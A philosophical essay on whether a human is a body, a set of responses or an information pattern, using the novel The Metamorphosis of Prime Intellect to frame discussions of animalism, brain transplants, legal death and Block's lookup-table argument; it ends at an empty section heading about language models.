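# Whether a human is a body, a fixed set of responses or an information pattern, and how a machine that serves humans would tell

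## What is being asked when we ask what a human is?

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, is about a computer that can do almost anything and has to do it for human beings. A computer scientist called Lawrence builds the computer, Prime Intellect, around the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov first set out together in a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human beings unless an order conflicts with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. The first two Laws refer to human beings and the Third is subject to them, so Prime Intellect cannot apply any of the Laws until it can tell a human from everything else.

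At first that is easy. Prime Intellect sits in a converted warehouse and talks to people through a television screen. It then learns to use a quantum effect in its chips to move and rearrange matter at any distance. The first person it heals this way is Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old woman dying in a nearby hospital. Because the First Law forbids it to stand by while people come to harm, it goes on to remake the universe, an event the characters call the Change, and ends death. Nearly six hundred years later in Williams's story, some people have had themselves turned into animals and others have "discorporated", or given up their bodies entirely. Prime Intellect still serves them. Caroline, young again and furious about the world it has made, tracks Lawrence down and asks him what his machine considers human.

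Lawrence's reply contains three possible answers. The first is that a human is a living body and lasts as long as that organism stays alive. The second is that a human is a response set, a complete list of what someone would do in reply to every possible input. The third, the pattern view, is that a human is the organisation of a mind, and that this organisation could survive in different matter. Lawrence rejects the first two ("a human isn't a body, and it isn't a fixed set of responses") and settles on a version of the third, which has problems of its own.

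### Four questions in one word

It is hard to judge any of the three views without knowing which question it is meant to answer. Philosophers discuss this topic as personal identity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns that the name covers a range of questions that are "at best loosely connected", and that many discussions don't make clear which one they address. Three of those questions matter here, and the novel adds a fourth.

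One question is what makes something a person at all. The usual answer goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times. This definition doesn't mention our species, so a Martian or a computer could qualify, and a human embryo does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions looser definitions. Roderick Chisholm requires only that a being be able to acquire such mental powers, and David Wiggins requires only that it belong to a kind whose healthy adults typically have them. A newborn baby probably fails Locke's test but passes both of these. Under any of these definitions, "person" and "member of the human species" are different ideas, but people constantly mix them in everyday talk because nearly every person they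 have met is a human.

Another question is about persistence, or continuing to exist from one time to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of picking out your own face in an old class photograph. Why is that child you, when the girl beside her is not? If we ask when a *person* at one time is the same as a *person* at another, we leave out the time before someone could think and any later time in an irreversible vegetative state, since on Locke's definition nobody is a person then. A better version starts from a person at one time and asks which *thing* at another time, person or otherwise, is that same individual. The two versions are equivalent only if whatever is a person could not exist without being one, a view called person essentialism, which philosophers dispute. Many other descriptions can stop applying to someone who still exists, as "student" does when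 a student graduates.

Lawrence makes this kind of assumption. He wonders aloud whether people who have altered themselves far enough "really aren't people any more", and concludes that in that case his machine has allowed them to die. The conclusion follows only if a person who stops being human also stops existing. Williams comes close to making the same assumption in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a commentary on the novel. He describes characters who have rigged their own brains to feel nothing but pleasure, and who never do anything else, as no longer "existing", even though the computer is still running them. He may be right about them, but the claims that they are no longer human and that they no longer exist need separate arguments.

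A separate question is what we have reason to care about in survival. Suppose surgeons are about to put your brain into another man's head, and neither of you can stop them. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, who should pay? The natural view, which Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks are among those to defend, is that the answer depends on which of you the patient will be. Other philosophers, most notably Derek Parfit, deny this. They think I have a selfish reason to care about someone tomorrow because he is psychologically continuous with me, meaning that an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and other mental states connects his mind to mine. If somebody else were connected to me in this way, I ought to transfer my concern to him. So I could conclude that I won't persist as the patient and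 still plan for him exactly as I would for myself.

The fourth question is whom a helper is bound to serve. A helper here is a system that can grant almost any request and is bound to serve certain beings, called its beneficiaries. A designer can settle this question by writing down who the beneficiaries are, whether every human organism, every being that meets Locke's definition, or only the people who have paid. The other three questions can't be settled this way, since nobody can decide by decree whether you were once an embryo. The designer can still get the answer badly wrong. In Williams's story, Lawrence defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens, so the machine shut down some four hundred inhabited worlds because their inhabitants might one day threaten human beings. Some of those inhabitants presumably reasoned as well as any human does, and the First Law would have covered them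 if Lawrence had written "person" instead of "human".

### Membership and re-identification

The question of whom to serve contains two questions. One is membership, or whether this is one of those I serve. The other is re-identification, or whether this is the one I served yesterday. A nurse coming on shift deals with both. She should look after the man in bed four because he is a patient on her ward, but whether to give him another dose of morphine depends on whether he is the man who had his at noon. She can be certain that he is her patient and still make a fatal mistake about which patient he is.

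The First of the Three Laws depends on whether someone is human, while the Second also depends on which human they are. In Williams's second chapter, Intellect 39, an earlier machine of Lawrence's, explains to a reporter that the First Law protects all humans equally. A robot therefore only needs to know that a stranger is human to pull them out of a river. Under the Second Law, an owner's orders override other people's, so the robot also has to know which human is its owner.

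Re-identification matters even more after the Change. Thrill-seekers known as Death Jockeys sign contracts that forbid Prime Intellect to rescue them before the instant of death, and it enforces the contracts even when they change their minds. Enforcement is defensible, if at all, only if the person begging for help is the person who signed. When Prime Intellect then revives the dead player, it has kept the First Law only if the person who wakes up is the person who died. If it has instead made a new person with the same face and memories, it has broken that law by letting a human die.

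### What "the same" can mean

That worry depends on a distinction between numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, and exact likeness. Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. If you lend a neighbour your ladder and he keeps it in his garage but brings back one of the same make, with the same dent and the same splash of paint, he has brought back a different ladder. A thing can also change a great deal and still be the same thing. A ladder that has rusted for twenty years and lost a rung is still the one you bought, though it looks very different.

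"Same" can also mean the same type or the same token. A type is a general form, and a token is one instance of it. Two people reading their own copies of the same novel have one type and two tokens between them. If one of them drops her copy in a puddle, she ruins the copy but not the novel. Much of the argument over the pattern view is about whether a person is more like the novel or the copy.

Two more terms, "necessary" and "sufficient", help separate a definition from a handy test. A condition is necessary if a thing cannot qualify without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses fingerprints to show that good evidence can be neither. A court may rightly conclude from matching prints that you are the burglar, but having your fingerprints is not necessary for being you, since you could survive losing all your fingers. It is not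 sufficient either, since somebody else could have prints just like yours.

Prime Intellect has been finding humans in its scans by what Williams calls "signatures", such as body temperature and certain electrical fields. These work well on the nurses and doctors, but Caroline weighs forty kilograms, is full of tumours and has no heartbeat. Nearly all of her signatures are off, and the machine needs several moments to work out that the object on the bed is a human being. She was human throughout. The signatures were only evidence of that, and they nearly failed with the patient who most needed the machine to get it right. Better sensors would have helped with Caroline, but they would not help with a man who has asked to become a tiger, because the difficulty there is in saying what the sensors should detect.

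Finally, identity is transitive: if *a* is *b*, and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. If the girl in the class photograph is the woman who got married in 1990, and that woman is the patient now asleep in the next room, then the girl is the patient, however much she has changed. Resemblance is not transitive. On a long strip of paint samples, each shade may be indistinguishable from its neighbour while the two ends are plainly cream and brown. Any theory that builds identity out of resemblance, or out of connections that can weaken at each step, has to explain how a relation that isn't transitive can produce one that is. Transitivity also raises a problem about copying. Identity holds in both directions, so if two people in two chairs were each identical to the one person who sat down yesterday, they would have to be identical to each other, and one person would be in both chairs.

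### "A different person since the accident"

When people say that a friend with a head injury is a different person since the accident, they are almost never making a claim about numerical identity, though the sentence taken literally is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that calling someone a different person from the one she used to be presupposes that she existed at the earlier time. "She" refers to one woman throughout, and the sentence means that she has changed in some important way, perhaps in her temper or her memory. A husband who says it doesn't mean that his wife has died. Even Bertrand Russell blurred this point when he wrote that before discussing survival after death we should get clear about the sense in which a man is the same person as he was yesterday.

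The husband's remark fits a different question, about what defines someone in her own eyes or in other people's, which is what "identity" usually means outside philosophy. Caroline has this question in mind when she tells Lawrence that her body has always defined her, and that her personality seems to have changed each time her body did. He answers that Prime Intellect would disagree, because it thinks of the person as the mind. They are addressing different questions. Caroline takes for granted that one woman lived through youth, pregnancy, old age, illness and youth again. She could be entirely right about how all this shaped her character, and the machine would still have to decide whether it all happened to the same woman.

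In ordinary life people rarely have to choose between the three answers, because a person's body, responses and information pattern normally stay together. A colleague who comes in on Monday has the same body she had on Friday, laughs at the same jokes and remembers the argument about the budget, so we can recognise her by any of the three. Dementia and coma partly separate them, but there is still a single living body for the family to visit, and one legal name for the patient. Philosophers have had to invent cases that separate them completely. In one, somebody replaces the memories of a man called Charlie with those of Guy Fawkes, who died in 1606, and we have to say whether the result is Charlie with a strange set of memories or Fawkes brought back to life.

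## Is a human a body?

On the first of Lawrence's three answers, the man with Guy Fawkes's memories is still Charlie, because Charlie is an organism and the same organism that sat down in the chair gets up from it. This view, which philosophers call animalism, holds that each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. Most animalists add that we persist as other organisms do, through physical continuity that doesn't depend on psychology.

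In *An Argument for Animalism*, Eric Olson (2003) takes animalism to be the claim that each of us is numerically identical to a certain human organism. He avoids the word "body" because he has never seen a good account of what makes something somebody's body. People talk of having a robotic body, for instance, but he thinks no animal could be made of metal. So an animalist could agree with Lawrence that a human isn't a body, if a body is something a person *has*, and still hold that a human lasts as long as one organism does.

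Animalism doesn't define "person" and is compatible with Locke's definition. Most animalists treat "person" as a word for a phase, like "teenager". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), they think a human animal ordinarily becomes a person at around the age of two and can continue to exist long after it stops being one.

Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant all denied animalism, the view that we are animals. Olson guessed in 2003 that nine in ten philosophers then writing about personal identity denied it or said things that ruled it out. Earlier philosophers mostly rejected it because they doubted that any material thing could think. Recent philosophers usually accept that matter can think, but reject animalism because they believe we go wherever our minds go.

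### The thinking-animal argument

Olson's case for the view has three premises.

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the thinking being sitting in your chair, and nothing else there thinks.

It follows that you are the animal. The argument is valid, as a parallel case shows. If there is a dog in the kitchen, every dog in the kitchen has eaten the roast, and Rex is the only thing in the kitchen that has eaten the roast, then Rex is a dog. So anyone who believes she isn't an animal has to reject one of the premises.

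Few philosophers deny that there is a human animal in your chair. If there were none there, there would presumably be none anywhere, and probably no organisms of any kind. Some theories do imply this, such as the theory that nothing can survive the loss of a single part. But theories that rule out organisms also tend to rule out the other things we might be.

Rejecting the second premise means saying that an organism with a healthy human brain and a long education cannot think. Sydney Shoemaker gives the best-known argument for this. He holds that a mental state must have its typical effects in the being that has the state, as when pain makes the one who feels it cry out. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that does most of our thinking, into another head, your present mental states would have their effects in the being with that head. So that being must be the one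 who has those states now. No organism moves with its cerebrum, so Shoemaker concludes that no organism ever had the states. The argument is ingenious, but its conclusion is very hard to believe because it implies that dogs, as well as human animals, cannot think.

That leaves the third premise. If the animal thinks and you are not the animal, then two beings are thinking your thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three awkward results. The first is that you and an organism are both reading this sentence. The second is that the organism, with a mental life just like yours, would be a person by Locke's definition. Because it persists physically, it couldn't be true that all people persist psychologically. The third is that you could never find out which of the two you are, because any reasoning that persuades you that you are the non-animal would lead the animal to the same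 conclusion about itself, and it would be wrong.

Harold Noonan tries to avoid the problem with a claim about grammar. He proposes that only beings with psychological persistence conditions count as people, and that the word "I" refers only to people. When the animal thinks "I am a person", its thought is then about you, and true. This avoids the third result, but it also means that a rational, self-aware creature can fail to be a person merely because of what it would take for it to survive. Olson objects that personhood would then have no moral or psychological importance, and I find it hard to see what other use the word "person" has.

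The argument has a weakness, which is that similar reasoning would prove you are a head. Your head apparently thinks too, as does all of you except your right leg, so replacing "animal" with "head" in each premise gives an equally neat proof. You can't be both an animal and a head. Peter van Inwagen's theory that living organisms are the only things made of parts would block the second proof, because there would be no such object as all of you except your leg. Olson admits that this will satisfy only people who already accept the theory. Without it, an animalist who denies being a head faces the same problem as someone who denies being an animal.

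### The foetus in the scan

A second, independent argument for animalism is that each of us seems to have once been a foetus. When parents look at an ultrasound picture of a 12-week-old foetus, they think they are looking at someone who will, if all goes well, be born, learn to talk and go to school. Yet no adult is psychologically continuous with a foetus of that age, since it has no memories or intentions to pass on. If we persist only through psychological continuity, none of us was ever a foetus, and the parents are looking at something that their child will later replace. Animalism allows the parents to be right, because it holds that we are organisms, and the foetus is the same organism as the later child.

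Similarly, the family of a man in a persistent vegetative state, who is biologically alive but has permanently lost his mental capacities, may decide that his life has no more value or even that he is no longer a person. They don't usually decide that he has gone and that some other living thing is now in his bed. Stephan Blatti extends this thought to our ancestors, arguing that if we are not animals, then neither were our parents, their parents and so on, and we must deny that we evolved from animals.

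An opponent can answer that we speak loosely in these cases. I might say "that's me" of a foetus as I would of a blue dot on a map, meaning only that it is closely connected with me. This is possible, but it looks strained because the parents mean it so literally, and because psychological theorists themselves rely on how people naturally describe cases when they argue from brain transplants.

### A life and the matter it passes through

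If a human is an organism, we might worry that she becomes a different one every few years, because her body keeps replacing its material. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021) reports Ron Sender and Ron Milo's estimate that about 330 billion of an adult's 30 trillion cells die each day, and that about as many new ones form. At that rate, the body makes as many cells as it contains in roughly 80 days, and its own weight in cells in a year and a half, both much less than the seven years that replacement is popularly believed to take.

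About 90 per cent of the cells the body replaces each day are blood cells. It is mostly replacing the same short-lived kinds repeatedly, so not every cell is new after 80 days. Other cells last far longer. Researchers can date them because nuclear weapons tests raised the level of radioactive carbon in the air in the 1950s and 60s, and a cell's DNA takes in a significant amount of new carbon only when cells divide. Dating by this method shows that fat cells turn over about every ten years, while the cells that make insulin renew slowly in early adulthood and stop after the age of 30, according to *Radiocarbon Tracers in Toxicology and Medicine*. *A Latent Cardiomyocyte Regeneration Potential in Human Heart Disease* reports that the DNA of heart-muscle cells in healthy people is on average only six years younger than the person.

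Ernst and Frisén (2015) explain in *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans* that most nerve cells in the brain form before birth and the body never replaces them. In people born before 1955, the DNA of these cells contains no carbon from the nuclear bomb tests. Researchers still disagree about how many new neurons adults add in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. One team identified a cluster of 201 cells there as neural stem cells, but another group reanalysed the data and found markers of a different cell type. The body does replace the brain's immune cells, the microglia, at a rate of about 28 per cent a year, and their average age is 4.2 years, according to *The Lifespan and Turnover of Microglia in the Human Brain*.

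An old woman still has some of the carbon she was born with, in the DNA of her neurons, but animalism doesn't require this for her to be the same human. Locke distinguished a mass of matter, which stays the same only while it keeps the same particles, from an oak or a horse, which stays the same as it takes in new particles and expels old ones, as long as "the same continued Life" goes on. He thought this was also true of a human animal. An organism is like a queue at a bakery, which continues as people join and leave, except that an organism also builds and repairs its own structure.

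Animalists disagree about whether a human organism must stay alive to keep existing. Organic animalists such as Olson and van Inwagen think it must, so strictly there is no such thing as a dead animal, and a corpse is something else. Somatic animalists such as David Mackie and Michael Ayers think an organism lasts as long as its parts keep enough of the arrangement that once made it capable of life. On their view, you will probably still exist for some days after your death, as a corpse. When Prime Intellect revives a Death Jockey whose body is still largely intact, a somatic animalist can say that the player existed throughout, while an organic animalist has to explain how a life that stopped and started again could be the same life.

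### Moving the brain

The standard objection to animalism uses the transplant in Shoemaker's argument. Surgeons put your cerebrum into another head, and the patient who wakes up remembers your childhood and is sure of being you. Most people agree with the patient. But the animal seems to have stayed behind. Olson points out that a detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is, whereas what remains on the table is an organism, and may still be alive if the surgeons spared its lower brain. The surgeons have moved an organ from one animal to another. Nothing can be separated from itself, so if you went with the cerebrum and the animal stayed behind, you and the animal were two things all along.

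Most animalists admit that the story is persuasive but ask what else we would have to accept if we believed it. Olson says that either you would stay behind or one of the premises about your chair is false, and he thinks the first is easier to accept. He thinks it seems wrong because nobody has had a brain transplant, so in real life a person with your memories and character is always you, and we have learned to treat conclusive evidence of identity as if it were identity. He also points out that if surgeons put each half of your cerebrum into a different head, both patients would be continuous with you, but they couldn't both be you. Even his opponents must therefore allow some exceptions to the rule that whoever is continuous with you is you.

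Paul Snowdon uses another case to weaken the intuition that people go with their brains. You have a brain tumour that will kill you unless you receive a healthy donated brain, but the operation will wipe out your memories, plans and preferences. Snowdon argues that it isn't obvious you would die, since the operation might save your life despite this terrible loss. Now suppose the new brain comes with the donor's memories. If it still isn't obvious that you have died, then it isn't obvious that the patient is the donor, or that people go with their brains. I think this argument works, but it shows only that the verdict against animalism isn't obvious, and that verdict could still be correct.

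I think Mark Johnston's objection is harder to answer. If the operation stopped while the cerebrum was between heads, and machines kept it alive and conscious, it would still think, so it would presumably be a person. But the animalist says that you are the animal left on the operating table. Either your skull already contained a person besides you, or the surgeons created one merely by cutting away the tissue around the cerebrum. And when they put the cerebrum into the new head, they apparently destroy that person by giving it a body.

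Some philosophers, including Rory Madden, have suggested a way to keep both animalism and the intuition. On this "new animalism", the surgeons cut the organism down to its brain, carry it across the room and give it new parts, rather than removing an organ from it. You go with your brain because *the animal* does, and the conscious thing in the tray is you, so Johnston's extra person never appears. It is hard to believe that a brain in a tray is a human animal that has lost its other parts. This is a little easier to believe of a whole brain, which includes the brainstem that controls breathing, than of a cerebrum alone. If the surgeons move only the cerebrum, what they leave on the table might still be breathing, and new animalists would have to say that it is not the organism that came in for surgery. They also can't make psychological continuity necessary for an organism's persistence,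 since every human organism was once an embryo with no psychology.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes animalism to entail that you have no self-interested reason to prefer a transplant of your cerebrum to annihilation. That holds only if self-interest has to follow identity, which Parfit denied. So even if the older animalists are right, you may still have reason to care what happens to the patient who receives your cerebrum. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), Marya Schechtman notes that biological theorists can accept that psychological continuity is tremendously important to us while denying that it makes us the same individual.

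### The statue and the marble

Other philosophers accept that a human animal sits where you sit, made of exactly the same matter as you, but deny that you are that animal. On their constitution view, the animal constitutes you as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. If vandals smash the statue, the marble is still there but the statue isn't, so the two must be different things even though they once filled the same space.

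Lynne Rudder Baker worked this out in most detail. She holds that a person is a being with a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself *as* oneself, and that a person exists for as long as that perspective does. To explain how two things can share one mind, she distinguishes having a property in one's own right from having it derivatively, because of what one constitutes or is constituted by. Suppose a marble statue of an ogre is three metres high and ugly. The marble would be that high even if it weren't a statue, so it has its height in its own right and the statue has it derivatively. The statue is ugly in its own right, and the marble is ugly only because it constitutes an ugly statue. In the same way, the animal feels pain in its own right and the person feels it derivatively, while the person has a first-person perspective in her own right and the animal has it derivatively.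 Baker can then reject Olson's third premise as ambiguous, since "the thinking being in your chair" could mean the animal or the person.

The constitution view fits the popular judgment about brain transplants and would allow a person to move to a robotic body. But several critics think the talk of borrowing only renames the problem, because there would still be two things in the chair having thoughts about lunch. Olson also objects that Baker's side likes to say we "are" animals, meaning that animals constitute us. He calls this "salesman's hype", since on the constitution view each of us is something other than an animal.

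Conjoined twins are a problem for every kind of animalist. In the rare condition called dicephalus, a fertilised egg divides only partly, and the twins grow up with separate heads and necks on a single torso. Jeff McMahan argues that they are two people and one animal. If so, at least one of them is not identical with an animal. Olson wrote in 2003 that in every actual case we count as many people as there are human animals, but these real twins look like an exception. An animalist could reply that they are two overlapping organisms, or that they are a single organism with two separate streams of thought. The first reply needs a good biological reason for counting two organisms, and the second has to explain why the twins' conversations with each other don't show that they are two people. If they are one organism, a machine that granted one wish per organism would give the twins a single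 wish to share.

### Legal definitions of death

The law uses the condition of the body to determine when a human life has ended. In the United States, most of the legal wording comes from the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute for the states to adopt. The Uniform Law Commission developed it in 1980 with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the Act, someone is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Neither test involves memory or character. A man in a vegetative state whose brainstem still works is legally alive, as an animalist would expect.

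The original reasoning behind the brain test was also about the organism. Its drafters believed that the brain keeps the body working as a unit, so that the rest of the body dies soon after the brain does. This was false. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, explains that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. An organic animalist may then have to say that some legally dead patients are still alive, unless losing the capacity to breathe unaided is enough to end a life. Anyone who wants to keep the brain test without settling whether it is enough will need another reason for the test. The obvious reason is that the patient's mind has gone, but that is not a reason an animalist would give.

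The Commission set up a committee to revise the Act. The committee had to decide, among other things, whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" and what to do about patients whose brains still regulate some hormones, according to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022). One proposal would have required permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes for a declaration of death. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* objected that doctors could then declare people in a persistent coma dead. But the wording it quotes joins the three conditions with "and", so doctors could not have declared a comatose patient dead while the patient was breathing unaided. The proposal did drop the requirement that *all* brain functions stop.

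The committee did not agree on a new Act. A discussion draft for the Commission's June 2023 session carried a notice that nobody had approved it. In January 2024, *By Statute or by Common Law?*, by the committee's leaders Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, described the effort as paused. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2021) describes how state laws and hospital practice differ over which medical standards to use and what to do when a family objects.

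Whether a loss is irreversible depends on what anyone can repair, so Caroline's stopped heart was reversible as soon as Prime Intellect could rebuild it. Doctors generally call a loss permanent when the function won't come back by itself and nobody is going to try to restore it, but a machine under the First Law always has to try. By either definition, such a machine would consider very few people dead until their bodies had fallen apart.

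### Altered and discarded bodies

According to animalism, an amputee who gets a metal leg is still the same individual, but the leg is no more part of her than her shoe is. Olson says the animal just gets smaller and has something inorganic attached to it. If she keeps replacing parts with artificial ones, she keeps shrinking. At some point too little living tissue remains to carry on a life, and she no longer exists, even if the remaining machine walks and talks exactly as she did. A transplanted kidney can become part of her because her body can take it into its own life, as it does with food.

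Changes to DNA are easier to survive. Organic animalists hold that a human survives if the same life processes continue, whatever happens to the genes, so a woman whose cells all received new genes while she went on breathing and digesting would survive. Even the man who asks to become a tiger might survive on this view, if his metabolism kept running through the change. He would not survive if Prime Intellect took him apart and assembled a tiger from the pieces. Somatic animalists also consider how much of the bodily structure he grew up with remains, and he may lose too much of it in becoming a tiger to survive.

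Discorporation ends the organism, so on both versions of animalism, the people in Williams's story who gave up their bodies died. What Prime Intellect has been running since might be a person by Locke's definition, and might deserve Prime Intellect's help, but it isn't the individual who asked to leave the body. A machine that accepted animalism would have to treat a request to discorporate as a request to be killed, and the First Law would require it to refuse, however confidently the person expected to wake up afterwards.

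## Is a human a fixed set of responses?

Lawrence's second answer is that a human is a response set. The old friends of a man who has discorporated might not accept that he is dead, because when they ask him about the summer they all worked at the cannery, he answers as he always did, with the same bad jokes. He has survived if being him just means answering in this way.

A response set is a function *f* from whole histories of inputs to responses, because what people say depends on what came before. A woman who hears "Do you take sugar?" for the third time in five minutes won't give the answer she gave the first time. If *i*₁, *i*₂, …, *i*ₙ are all the inputs she has received so far, in order, then *f*(*i*₁, *i*₂, …, *i*ₙ) is what she does next. The function has a value for every possible history, including those that never happen, so it covers what she would have said if she had grown up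 in another country. If people are partly random, *f* can give the probability of each response instead.

The idea that a human is a fixed set of responses comes from a theory of mind. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that calling someone intelligent describes what he is able and inclined to do, not a hidden cause of his behaviour, just as calling a glass brittle means that it breaks easily. A year later, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing thought passing was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think in its own way and fail.

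Ryle and Turing asked whether something has a mind. The response-set view also holds that something's responses determine whose mind it has. But if something could give all the right answers without thinking, giving all of a person's answers would hardly be enough to be that person.

### Block's table

The American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first stated Turing's idea in its most defensible form, which is that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Requiring only the capacity allows for intelligent people who are paralysed or choose to act stupid.

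Block then imagined a team of programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side consistent, they might write the replies that a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A machine is given the list and only searches it. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and prints its next line. When the judge types again, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and prints the fourth. The machine would pass Turing's test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

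The table would be enormous. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000 possible histories after one turn, a million after two and 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, after twenty, and the table must contain a reply for each. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would require the atoms of about ten billion Earths. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a test of a hundred sentences drawn from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones.

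Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is the same thing as the capacity to reply sensibly, then one can't exist without the other, even in an imaginary case. This is a good argument against that definition, but Turing's test is still fairly secure as a source of evidence. Since nobody could build the full table, any machine that answers sensibly through long and varied questioning must be producing its answers in some other way.

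Some philosophers suspect Block of prejudice against unfamiliar minds, but he says he would accept Martians who wrote for our journals as intelligent, even if they processed information quite differently from us. He excludes only processing as simple as looking up an entry in a table.

Another reply, which Block credits to Daniel Dennett, is that intelligence is the capacity to answer sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. That would exclude the table, but only by restricting how the answers are produced, and Block points out that this concedes his main claim. It doesn't help the response-set view, on which only the responses should matter.

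*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a behaviourist could deny that the machine is intelligent without looking inside it. But Block also extends the example to a robot. If its senses can deliver only a finite number of distinguishable signals in a given time, a large enough table could cover everything it sees and does, and it is hard to find any behaviour that would reveal the table.

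### Where the table came from

Block accepts the objection that somebody must have thought of all those replies. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and colleagues can praise that programmer for it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man can make brilliant moves without knowing much about chess.

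Block thinks, however, that the table would be unintelligent whatever its origin. If a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmers, it would still only be looking up entries. Such an accident is possible in principle but extremely unlikely. If each of 10⁶⁰ entries had just two candidates and only one made sense, the chance of getting them all right would be one in 2 to the power of 10⁶⁰. Anyone who found a working table could therefore safely conclude that there had been a mind somewhere in its history.

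Block allows that the programmers might use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. To fill in her last reply in each conversation, they would have to keep track of what she remembered, what she had just said and how annoyed she was getting. If they did this in enough detail, the process might itself amount to thinking, and something very like Bertha would have thought through every conversation before the judge arrived. The finished table would then be like a collection of her letters, with one for every possible occasion. You could look up what Bertha would think of your new haircut, but nobody would be thinking about it as you did so.

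### Two meanings of "fixed"

Lawrence denies that a human is a *fixed* set of responses. A fixed set of responses could be a list of what someone would do now, which has to stay the same for her to remain the same person. It could also be a function *f* from whole histories to responses, which never changes because it already contains every way she could learn or change. After a history *h*, her current list is the function *f*ₕ, where *f*ₕ(*k*) is her response to *h* followed by *k*. Each new experience can change *f*ₕ, while *f* stays the same.

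A person is clearly not the same thing as a list of their current habits. Someone who learns Portuguese has new responses to thousands of sentences and is still the person who signed up for the class. Even the broad habits that psychologists call personality traits change a good deal over a lifetime. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combines eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rises by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. A fall of 0.78 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 22nd percentile.

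Traits also go up and down along the way. Wright and colleagues added up the yearly changes in each trait's average, regardless of direction, and got between 1.3 and 1.9 standard deviations per trait, though random fluctuations in the estimates probably inflate these totals. Most people don't expect this much change. In a separate survey, 887 Americans rated the five traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else they were asked about, including self-esteem and loneliness.

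Older data show some of these changes going in the same direction. *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits* cites a meta-analysis of 92 longitudinal studies that found a robust rise in conscientiousness and emotional stability through midlife.

A group's average can stay the same while its members change, for example if half become more outgoing and half become less so. Psychologists therefore also measure rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. For the medical students in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, this correlation averaged 0.56 over six years. First-year scores accounted for only about a third of the differences between students in the sixth year, although some of the rest was measurement error.

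One of the two measures can show change while the other shows stability. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* cites one meta-analysis that found significant trait change during psychotherapy and another that found very high stability in clinical samples. Both could be right, because if every patient becomes less anxious by the same amount, average anxiety falls but the patients' ranking stays the same.

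### One function, many beings

The function over whole histories accounts for all this. A Portuguese lesson is one more input, and *f* already includes what the student would say after it. But different beings could have the same function. If two newborn babies had the same *f*, and one grew up in Lisbon and the other in Oslo, they could have no language, friends or memories in common by the age of thirty. If having the same function made them one person, that person would be living in both cities. Adding their actual histories to the definition would distinguish them, but it wouldn't distinguish two such babies in identical nurseries who saw and heard exactly the same things.

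The function can also leave out what someone feels. Block describes Hilary Putnam's imaginary community of perfect actors, who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and a community of pretenders, who show pain but feel none. He also describes a computer that predicts what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another that does so by simulating your neurons. He suspects that neither would be thinking, though he admits he has only sketched the argument. Whether or not he is right, both computers would share your responses, so those responses can't show whether the computers think.

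Deciding what counts as an input is also hard. Suppose a falling brick damages a woman's brain and she can no longer recognise faces. If inputs are only what she perceives through her senses, the damage has changed *f* itself, and on this view the woman in hospital is someone new. If the damage is also an input, then *f* covers everything that could happen to her body and how her body would respond. A ladder has a function of that kind too, so *f* would describe how a physical object behaves rather than what makes someone a particular person.

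Nobody could discover the whole of *f* by watching someone, either. A person lives only one history, so a record of their inputs and outputs covers only the inputs they actually received. Anyone who uses such a record to specify the person to an AI has to fill in the rest of *f* from a theory of the person or by guessing.

### Language models that answer as particular people

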